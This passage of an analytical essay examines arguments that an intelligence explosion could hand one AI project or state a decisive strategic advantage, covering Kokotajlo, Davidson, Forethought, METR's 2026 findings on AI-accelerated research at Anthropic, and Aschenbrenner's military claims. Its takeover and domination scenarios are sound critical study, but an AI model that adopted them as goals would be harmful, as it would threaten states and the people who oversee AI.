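Critics of the idea that a single project could take over argued that, to pull away from everyone else, it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which each project makes discoveries and decides whether to publish or hoard them. Every project can use all the published ideas as well as its own secret ones. Suppose the world publishes 90 ideas a year, the leading project finds and hides 10, and the runner-up finds and hides 8. The leader gains 100 usable ideas a year and the runner-up 98. The leader makes only a small share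 of the discoveries, but its lead over the runner-up grows by two ideas a year.

The leader would have to keep its discoveries secret. Britain tried to stop its industrial technology from spreading, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. Kokotajlo thought an AI project would leak less than a whole economy, and that spying would not speed up tenfold just because research did. Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project had not enabled the Soviet Union to close the gap at once. A leader also would not have to sell its discoveries to survive, since DeepMind was losing roughly a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept funding it.

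In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" and the front-runner's lead falls from a year to six months as ideas leak out. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution, which implies a speedup of 30 to 300 times. But he began with a speedup of 10 to 100 times, which would make six months equal to only 5 to 50 years. The lower figure is far short of the 30 years he said a conqueror needs.

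Kokotajlo also considered whether countries that fell behind could form a coalition, sharing their research with one another and withholding it from the leader. He thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI progress comes largely from a few brilliant people talking face to face. That argument looks weaker now that the best models depend on huge numbers of chips, which a coalition can refuse to sell. He added that a successful coalition would be a project with a decisive advantage. But an alliance of most of the world's governments dominating one holdout is nearly the opposite of what the recursion argument predicts.

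### The mistake in the model

Kokotajlo himself raised the most damaging objection in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where he wrote, "My original argument was wrong." He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

Suppose a rival gains 100 ideas a year and the leader is 300 ideas ahead. The rival needs three years to reach the leader's present position. If research everywhere becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and needs less than four months, even if the leader keeps all its secrets.

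The lead it needs has also shortened, from 30 years to 3, which is what had misled him. But the required lead is still 3,000 ideas, because three years at the new speed produce as many ideas as 30 years at the old one. The leader has 300, so it has to hoard ten times as much as it did at the start, whether progress is fast or slow.

Kokotajlo compared competing AI projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, if projects share nothing, the follower in Bostrom's one-year takeoff stays exactly six months behind. But if 90 percent of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars, as published research helps every project, the distance still grows slightly while the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. A leader that produces only a small part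 of the world's progress will therefore struggle to turn a short lead into domination.

Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage if a project could keep it. He guessed that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably keep such a lead, but he gave no calculation for the 30 percent figure. He also agreed with a commenter that spying and leaking would speed up less than the technology because they depend on people, but he was unsure whether this would make up for the shrinking lead.

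His review also quotes Christiano's concession that a major world power might well pull ahead technologically and "eventually be able to win a war handily". Christiano expected this to happen over shorter and shorter periods as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo answered that a company would not need to fight the US government if it could take over the government from within, using AI to help with lobbying and activism.

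### Power without an explosion

In 2008, the case for a single winner relied heavily on speed, since nobody can copy a discovery that its owner exploits within a week. Refuting a hard takeoff therefore removed the main reason to expect domination. By 2019, the leading defender of a slow takeoff accepted that one country might outclass the rest, and Sotala had described takeovers that needed neither speed nor superintelligence, so evidence against a hard takeoff no longer refuted the security claim. A hard takeoff would not guarantee domination either, since an AI that improved itself in a single afternoon might still be unable to stop an enemy submarine from launching its missiles.

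The security claim became harder to refute, but it lost its simplest support, the prospect of a project winning within a week and hardly needing secrecy or allies. A project that takes several years to win has to guard its discoveries the whole time, while its rivals can spy on it, hire its staff, pool their research or attack its buildings. In Bostrom's moderate takeoff, the leader wins only if the follower learns little from it, and in Kokotajlo's corrected model, only if the leader does a large share of the world's research in secret.

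A large state can meet those conditions more easily than a company. It can classify research, pay for it for years without revenue, and force competing firms to work together.

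## From one self-improving program to a workforce of AI researchers

Early accounts of an intelligence explosion usually featured a single program that rewrote its own code. But developers improve language models by writing code, running experiments, reading the results and then training a successor. Nobody knows how to make a model much cleverer by editing its weights directly. Between 2021 and 2025, writers on the subject therefore replaced the single program with a workforce of many model copies doing the jobs of a laboratory's staff. People can count workers, chips and months of research, so they could begin to test the claim that progress would accelerate.

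Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made an early version of this argument in his 2021 blog series *The Most Important Century*. He coined the term PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", to describe any AI or group of AIs that could do all the human work needed to speed up science. He argued that for most of history, more resources had supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. This loop broke when richer families stopped having more children, but AI could restore it, because a rich society can copy software as fast as it can buy computers. He put the chance of AI this powerful at more than 10 percent by 2036 and about 50 percent by 2060.

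Solomonoff had described a similar population explosion in 1985. In Karnofsky's version, AI would speed up other sciences as well as AI research, and no program had to understand its own design. AI would have to take over every part of the work, though, because any task left to people could hold up the rest.

Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a company with enough chips to train a leading model could then use them to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. These copies might do the work of far fewer human researchers. If a copy had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, even 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

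*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates how fast such a workforce would grow. In early 2025, the computing power needed to run a model of given ability was falling about tenfold each year, and the stock of chips for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. If these trends continued, the number of AI researchers would grow 25-fold each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent. If AI and human research effort were equal at the start of a year, their total would be about 13 times as large by the end.

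MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that governments would not speed up to match technological progress. If the twentieth century had run ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Having too little time to decide is a danger to states even if no state gets ahead of the others.

### Davidson's three-year estimate

In 2023, Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, built a numerical model of this workforce. It tracks effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Developers can raise it by spending more, buying better chips or finding better algorithms. In the model, AI can take over each kind of mental work once effective compute reaches a certain level, which varies by task. As AI takes over more work, including chip design and AI research, effective compute grows faster and AI can take over the next tasks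 sooner.

Suppose, for illustration, that automating all human work takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating the first fifth. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, closing that gap takes four years. If automation raises the growth rate to a hundredfold a year after two years, the total falls to three years.

Davidson's own headline estimate was also that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level AI, so he would have counted only that last year and called it a moderate takeoff.

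The estimate depends heavily on the size of the gap between the first fifth and the whole, which nobody had measured. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where readers can try other values. The model also gave governments something to act on, because its inputs include money and chips. A state can subsidise a data centre or stop a shipment of chips, whereas it could do little about a brilliant program on somebody's desktop.

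### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

In their 2025 Forethought paper, Davidson and Daniel Eth asked whether AI progress would still accelerate if the supply of chips stopped growing once AI could do all AI research. They called such an acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

In their simplest example, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of its software. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. Then the two AIs finish the second doubling in six weeks, and infinitely many doublings fit into the first eight months.

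Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, so progress accelerates if the next doubling takes less than twice as much work. The returns to research, r, express the same condition. Let E be the total research effort so far and S the efficiency of the software, both starting at 1. By the definition of r,

S = E^r

The number of AI researchers on fixed chips rises in proportion to S, so in suitable units of time

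dE/dt = E^r

The time that total research, E, takes to double is then proportional to E^(1−r). Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last, or about 0.87 times as long for r = 1.2 and 1.15 times as long for r = 0.8. Progress accelerates when r is above 1.

Doublings of software efficiency follow a slightly different rule. Each doubling requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). It takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous doubling, which is about 0.89 and 1.19 times as long for the same two values of r. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the later ones take the times shown below.

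| Doubling of software efficiency | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 36 | 30 | 27 |
| Third | 42 | 30 | 24 |
| Fourth | 50 | 30 | 21 |
| Fifth | 60 | 30 | 19 |
| Tenth | 143 | 30 | 11 |
| First ten together | 738 | 300 | 188 |

With r at 1.2, the equation reaches infinity after 275 days. Real software would hit some limit first, and r would fall as the software approached that limit.

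Whether r is above or below 1 matters a great deal to the theory but less to a rival government. After 188 days, the project with r at 1.2 has software 1,024 times as efficient as when it started, and the project with r at 0.8 has software about 23 times as efficient. A competitor still relying on human researchers would have good reason to fear either project. Even at r = 0.7, Forethought calculates a gain of about thirtyfold in a little under a year. That is perhaps similar to the current yearly improvement in the best systems, which comes partly from more and better chips.

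### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human effort has grown. For algorithms of all kinds, Forethought cites a median improvement of 28 percent a year on problems with large datasets. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, though Forethought gives this rough estimate little weight.

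Of the areas with a full analysis, image recognition is the closest match to modern AI. Its median estimate of r is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for the other areas are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

Forethought then adjusts r upward for two reasons. Developers also improve models after the main training, for instance by giving them tools, and new models can do things that old ones could not do however much was spent on them. Each adjustment might as much as double r, which brings Forethought's best guess to between 1 and 4. It then lowers that range to between 0.5 and 2 because the supply of chips is fixed.

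That range leaves the question open. The adjustments are matters of judgement, and they are as large as the differences the estimates are supposed to settle. Chan and colleagues' later central estimates are all above 1 (1.2 to 1.9), but they rest on limited data.

How far an explosion would go also depends on more than whether r is above 1. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden include three other quantities: the initial speed-up from putting AI researchers to work, the distance to the limits of software, and the loss of efficiency when many researchers work in parallel. If software could become only ten times as efficient as it was when AI research was first fully automated, even a high r would produce only a short burst of progress.

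### Experiments need chips too

The most serious objection to these estimates is that some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from increased computing power. Both research effort and the computing power available for experiments grew over the decades the data cover. Adding a thousand researchers would not help much if they all had to wait for the same computers.

How much a shortage of chips would slow an intelligence explosion depends on how much labour and compute each contribute to research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses a formula suggested by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Kwa (2026) applies it to Anthropic, but it can also be used to estimate the effect of a chip shortage. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the workforce would multiply research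 speed by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Progress would then accelerate only if each doubling of efficiency took less than 1.46 times as much research as the last, which requires r to be above 1.8 instead of 1. A value of 1.8 is near the top of Chan and colleagues' range.

The threshold falls back to 1 if better software reduces the computing power needed for experiments as fast as it reduces the amount needed to run AI researchers. Forethought argues that this could happen to a large extent. If someone could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers might also find more bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the answer is clear.

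This reply fails if the experiments that matter are the largest ones. Some algorithms show a benefit only at a scale nobody has tried before, and a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips cannot keep reaching new scales. Forethought accepts that researchers may have been making the easy discoveries available at each new level of computing power. If so, returns to research would fall more steeply once computing power stopped growing.

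The econometric evidence is mixed. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and estimated how easily labour could replace computing power in research. In their basic model, the substitution was fairly easy, which makes an intelligence explosion more likely. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two inputs became complements, so more of one was of little use without more of the other. The result depends on which experiments a laboratory needs, and data from four companies are not enough to determine that.

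Training time is a second obstacle, because a new model can take months to train however many researchers there are. Forethought suggests using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If software becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer could make the next training run a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a better model. The paper concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

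### From more code to faster research

By 2026 companies were publishing figures on their own automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures quantity and not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

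People can misjudge such gains badly. In an early 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned open-source programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, yet the programmers believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI made returning programmers 18 percent faster and new recruits 4 percent faster, but both estimates were consistent with no effect. The true gains may have been much larger, because some of the programmers and tasks that stood to benefit most were missing from the trial. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, which makes a fair trial hard to run.

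The fourfold gain reported in the survey is also harder to interpret than it looks. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict reading, in which the company would be just as happy without AI if its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The article calls a gain that large very unlikely.

Kwa estimated the gain from the code instead. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI multiplies their code by eight without helping with anything else, a standard economic model gives

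8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

so each researcher gets about 2.8 times as much done. The estimate changes little if coding and other work are moderately harder or easier to substitute for each other. It would fall to about 2 if AI wrote nearly twice as many lines for the same job, and Kwa's central guess was about 2.5. His formula for labour and chips then turns a 2.8-fold gain for researchers into research that is only about 1.8 times as fast overall. Eight times the code and less than twice the research speed are therefore compatible.

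More code does not show that AI can choose what to work on, either. Anthropic's models have improved at speeding up the code that trains a small model, but that task has a fixed goal. They made the code three times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another test, AI agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the performance gap between the two models, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

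Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models to suggest a better next step. An AI judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent for the best model in November 2025. The rise suggests that the models' research judgement is improving, but the 64 percent figure is less impressive because Anthropic deliberately selected moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

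### How much faster progress has become

The most direct evidence on the overall pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

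Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from other companies gives 1.4, which METR says may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, exaggerating its later gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it is a weaker guide to open-ended work.

The acceleration could have causes other than AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

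This was faster than some specialists had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The acceleration is visible when unreleased models are included, but Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at released models could still see a steady pace with a single jump when Mythos arrived.

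Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling the pace of overall AI progress implies a more than twofold increase in research labour. Part of earlier progress came from bigger training runs, which AI assistance does not enlarge. If software had supplied half of the growth, it would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, and if it had supplied two thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. She then assumes that labour and chips matter equally in finding better software, so labour has to rise by the square of that increase, or four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate of the increase in labour to about ten times.

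Under Kwa's formula, a 3.5-fold gain in labour is enough to double research speed. Most of the difference from Cotra's tenfold figure comes from her separate treatment of training compute and her allowance for harder discoveries. She deduced her figure from METR's twofold one, so it is not independent evidence for METR's. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure, but self-reports have been badly wrong before.

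None of these figures measures r on a fixed stock of chips. Anthropic's staff still set the direction of research in 2026, and Kwa estimated that computing power was growing threefold a year. A doubled pace could be a one-off gain from better tools, after which progress stays twice as fast as before. It could also be the first stage of compounding, in which each new model raises the pace again. Cotra's naive extrapolation of the compounding case leads to superintelligence within a year. The next few generations of models should help show which is happening, particularly if the pace keeps rising faster than the supply of chips can explain.

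METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. Outsiders cannot check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence METR considered most informative, to remove information it said "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions fit Kokotajlo's corrected model, in which a leader keeps its advantage only by hiding a large share of its discoveries.

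Secrecy also leaves other governments to guess how fast the leader is moving. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the public version of an August report, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of its research. The private version put the central estimate at just under double and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. A foreign intelligence service that read only the public version would have missed that uncertainty. If it had stolen the private version, it would have had reason to think the company was hiding something.

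## Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", 2024

Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote that America's leading AI laboratories were handing the key secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". He had worked at OpenAI on how to control superintelligence until the company fired him in April 2024. He says it fired him for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document that OpenAI considered sensitive, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. In June he published a 165-page series of essays, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, and launched an AGI investment fund, which gave him a financial interest in his forecasts.

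Shulman, Bostrom and Kokotajlo had each worked on parts of the recursion argument. Aschenbrenner put all five steps into one story with dates, and concluded that the US government would have to take charge of building superintelligence.

### A hundred million researchers

Aschenbrenner opens the second essay, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, with Good's paragraph on the ultraintelligent machine. Like Chalmers, he ends the quotation just before the condition that the machine be docile. He does devote another essay to control, which he calls an unsolved but solvable problem.

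Aschenbrenner's argument depends on AI that can do an AI researcher's job. In *From GPT-4 to AGI* he calls this "strikingly plausible" by 2027. The computing power used for training and the efficiency of algorithms had each been growing about threefold a year. He expected these trends to bring another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, which he likened to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-schooler. AI would not need to master robotics or laboratory biology first, because an AI researcher's job is to read papers, think of ideas, test them on a computer and interpret the results. Some of the field's biggest advances were very simple changes to the code.

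He then estimated how many of these researchers the world's chips could run. In 2024 OpenAI charged about three cents for a thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, from its GPT-4 Turbo model. An hour on an Nvidia A100 chip cost about a dollar, the price of 33,000 tokens. Aschenbrenner expected the equivalent of tens of millions of these chips by 2027. With 30 million of them,

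30 million × 33,000 ≈ 1 trillion tokens an hour

Aschenbrenner guessed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so a trillion tokens an hour would match roughly 170 million people thinking day and night. He rounded this up to 200 million and set aside half the chips for experiments, which left the equivalent of 100 million people.

The figure of 100 tokens a minute is the weakest part of the calculation, because a person's inner monologue leaves out most of what the brain is doing. If a model needed a hundred tokens to do what a person does with one, the estimate of 100 million researchers would fall to one million. But a leading laboratory had only a few hundred researchers, so Aschenbrenner's conclusion can hold even if the token figure is very wrong.

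The automated researchers could also work faster than people. Aschenbrenner used a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, under which a developer can swap k³ copies of a model for one copy that runs k² times as fast. He concluded that a developer could trade copies running at five times human speed for a million copies running at 100 times human speed. This seems to count the original speed twice. If each copy already works five times as fast as a person, his 100 million human-equivalents are only 20 million copies, and making them 20 times faster leaves about 220,000. He expected the number of copies to recover soon anyway, because the researchers' first task would be to make their own software 10 or 100 times faster.

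If better algorithms triple efficiency each year, ten years of progress multiply it by about 100,000. Aschenbrenner thought automated researchers could make that progress in one year, a tenfold speedup. He called this conservative because he expected about a million times as much research effort. If every doubling of the workforce speeds up research by the same percentage, he was assuming only 12 percent per doubling. Kwa's formula for Anthropic gives 46 percent, so Aschenbrenner's tenfold figure is modest unless a shortage of chips strictly limits how fast research can go.

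### His answers to the bottlenecks

Aschenbrenner thought the most important obstacle to an intelligence explosion was a shortage of chips for experiments, which would keep it from happening overnight. But he expected automated researchers to waste much less computing power. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding silly bugs and running only the most informative experiments could reduce the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. An intern told him about spending months proposing experiments to a senior researcher who could usually predict the result without running them. An AI that had studied every experiment the laboratory ever ran might have even better intuition. It could also test ideas on small models, and he expected clusters large enough to train 100,000 models of GPT-4's level in a year.

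Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury had a good counterexample. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the laboratories make most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury attributed this to academics not having enough chips. Aschenbrenner replied that few academics had worked on large language models, and that they didn't know the laboratories' unpublished methods and couldn't think at 100 times human speed. He added that Google DeepMind reportedly had far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI but was not far ahead.

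These replies weaken the comparison, but they don't show that a tenfold speed-up is possible. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, Forethought asked AI researchers to imagine a company replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast. The interviews suggested that experiments would probably be a bottleneck even with 900 times the labour, but that AI could probably get significantly more out of the same chips. This supports Aschenbrenner's reasoning, but not his estimate of a tenfold speed-up.

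A second obstacle is that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be much harder to automate than the rest. Aschenbrenner accepted this and allowed a couple of extra years for it:

| Period | What AI can do | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | Most engineering, with blind spots elsewhere | 1.5 to 2 times |
| 2027–28 | Over 90 percent of AI research | 3 times or more |
| 2028–29 | All of it | 10 times or more |

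Two further objections are that new discoveries keep getting harder to make, so the hundred million researchers might be just enough to keep progress at its present rate, or progress might leap ahead and then fizzle out. To the first, Aschenbrenner replied that it would be a strange coincidence if the existing trend required exactly a millionfold increase in effort. To the second, he replied that efficiency had improved about a hundredfold in four years while the research staff of a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold. That implies an r of about 2, at the top of Forethought's later range, but it attributes none of the improvement to the laboratories' growing stock of chips. His better reply was that such a large workforce could produce an enormous one-off gain even if the process did not sustain itself.

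Aschenbrenner also thought another 100,000-fold gain was physically possible, because people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that AI models need. A 10²⁵-fold gain is clearly impossible, since it would let someone train GPT-4 with fewer than ten arithmetic operations. Like Forethought later, he would trade part of the gain for faster training, using one of the five tenfold steps to cut runs from months to days.

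Aschenbrenner concluded that getting from fully automated research to superintelligence would probably take about a year, and at most a few years. Davidson and Houlden were more cautious, giving about a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress. At the rates Aschenbrenner used, three years of progress in chips and algorithms together is a thousandfold gain, while he expected a 100,000-fold gain from algorithms alone.

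### The Gulf War as a model

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate what a technological lead does in battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits the coalition's guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, and estimates its technological lead at 20 to 30 years.

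Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of normal progress, giving the leader a military advantage like the coalition's over Iraq in the Gulf War. Shulman and Armstrong relied on the same multiplication in 2011.

Aschenbrenner also thought that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if the intelligence explosion were rapid. A tenfold speedup alone would not make so short a lead decisive, so he relied on the difference between human-level and superhuman AI. A state with the first superintelligences might shut down its rival's forces by hacking, threaten every enemy leader with small drones, or develop diseases for which only it had the cure.

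Aschenbrenner argued that nuclear weapons would not protect the rival. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones could slip across the border and sabotage the weapons. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. As evidence that missile defence works, he pointed out that Israel and its allies had recently stopped 99 percent of about 300 missiles from Iran.

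The Gulf War is a poor guide to a conflict of that kind. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition still left Saddam Hussein in power. The coalition's superior weapons had also taken decades to develop and produce, and were already in service with trained crews when the war began. The war is good evidence of what a 20-year lead in fielded weapons can do, but superintelligence would at first provide only a lead in designs.

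The missile figures also weaken Aschenbrenner's argument. If Iran's 300 missiles had carried nuclear warheads, three would have got through even with a 99 percent interception rate.

Aschenbrenner also compares AGI with the atomic bomb and superintelligence with the hydrogen bomb, which was a thousand times as powerful and came only seven years later. But the United States did not gain dominance over the Soviet Union from its three-year lead in hydrogen bombs.

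### A named rival and a government project

Miller's fictional presidents had also raced against China, but Aschenbrenner described how China might actually compete. It could already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100. He estimated that Huawei's best AI chip delivered a third to a half of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's equivalent. China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total, so it might build the largest data centres sooner. It could steal whatever algorithms it lacked, because a spy could explain the essentials in an hour-long phone call. It could also steal a finished automated researcher and begin its own intelligence explosion.

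Aschenbrenner saw no hope in a treaty. In the 1980s the superpowers could safely cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side little. If a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, a country could win the race by cheating. He wanted the democracies to gain a clear lead, preferably two years, and use part of it to work on safety. With a lead of only two months, he expected both sides to rush through the intelligence explosion without checking their work. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, too, a leader can be more cautious when its rivals are further behind.

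Aschenbrenner proposed that once American victory was certain, Washington would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting limits on its own AI. He hoped this would prevent a last desperate attack. In a footnote he admitted that every country would have a strong incentive to disable its rivals' data centres before someone pulled irreversibly ahead. A two-year lead would give the other side two years to do so. He also did not explain why China would trust a promise from a country that was about to become strong enough to break it.

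*The Project* sets out who should run AGI development. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to become seriously alarmed around 2026 or 2027 and to have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the mood to change as it had at the start of the Covid pandemic. In late February 2020 hardly anyone in authority seemed worried, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars.

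Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the government would not have to own the laboratories. It might contract with them as it does with Boeing, or bring them and the cloud companies into a joint venture, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site. He argued that private companies could not develop superintelligence safely, because they could not keep out Chinese spies and commercial competition would push them to skip precautions. A chief executive with sole command of superintelligence might also be able to overthrow the government, so Aschenbrenner wanted the courts, Congress and the military's chain of command to control it.

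Aschenbrenner called his main claim, that the government would step in whether anyone liked it or not, descriptive. But he also called the government project "the only sane one" of the options, which is a recommendation. Presenting the recommendation as a forecast makes it harder to argue with, because critics who think the project is unwise seem to be merely complaining about the inevitable.

Shulman and Armstrong had foreseen an "AI Manhattan Project", and Bostrom had expected governments to nationalise the leading effort. None of them gave a date or told a particular government to start. Aschenbrenner supplied a schedule, a count of researchers and chips, an estimate of China's industrial strength and a list of tasks for the US government. These details made the argument much easier to act on and easier to check. They added little support for step 4, which rested on one historical war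 and a list of imagined weapons.

### Factories, submarines and time

Fearon answers Aschenbrenner by name in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He imagines that AGI produces brilliant ideas for a drone swarm. Someone would still have to build the factories and organise production, which would take thousands of small decisions on which people disagree. The armed forces would also have to learn to use the swarm, which would take thousands more.

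Aschenbrenner answered that robots would build the robots, so factories would multiply as quickly as software improved. He conceded that it might take a few years to perfect the robots, test them in the real world and produce enough of them to run the first factories. This delay matters for the claim that a lead of months could be decisive. If the leader gets superintelligence in January 2030 and needs three years to build its sensors, drones and interceptors, a rival six months behind gets superintelligence in July 2030 and has two and a half years to prepare its defences before the weapons are ready.

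The rival's task is also easier, because it only has to keep the ability to destroy some of the attacker's cities, not match the new weapons. If AGI could break into the computers that control nuclear weapons, Fearon suggests disconnecting them from every network. If it could predict a general's decisions, the general could decide by tossing a coin in private. A missile shield could not stop weapons that arrive by other routes, and Fearon asks why a country that cannot keep out drug smugglers should expect to keep out small nuclear devices. He admits that AGI might detect every smuggler too, which he says "would really be something," but he says no more about it.

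A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI makes a similar point about old technology. A nuclear warhead needs little more than a core of fissile material and conventional explosives, and missiles can run on technology from the 1950s. Submarines are small, scattered across a vast ocean, and able to stay hundreds of feet down indefinitely. The commentary accepts that AGI might easily defeat such forces but calls this "far from obvious".

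An attacker needs to find nearly all of a country's missile submarines. Suppose ten are at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, it destroys all ten only 60 percent of the time, and a single survivor can carry enough warheads to ruin a large country. Even with a 99 percent chance against each, at least one submarine survives in about one attack in ten.

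Fearon also cites Edward Geist, who wrote a book on AI and nuclear war. Geist argues that no computer could combine readings from thousands of sensors into a reliable picture of every hidden weapon, because the problem is too complex and the information too incomplete. Mathematical limits of this kind can be misleading, since AlphaFold predicts how real proteins fold well even though the problem is intractable in standard theoretical models. But AlphaFold learned from a huge collection of known structures, and nobody has data on successful nuclear first strikes. Simulations could fill the gap only if their designers already knew which details mattered.

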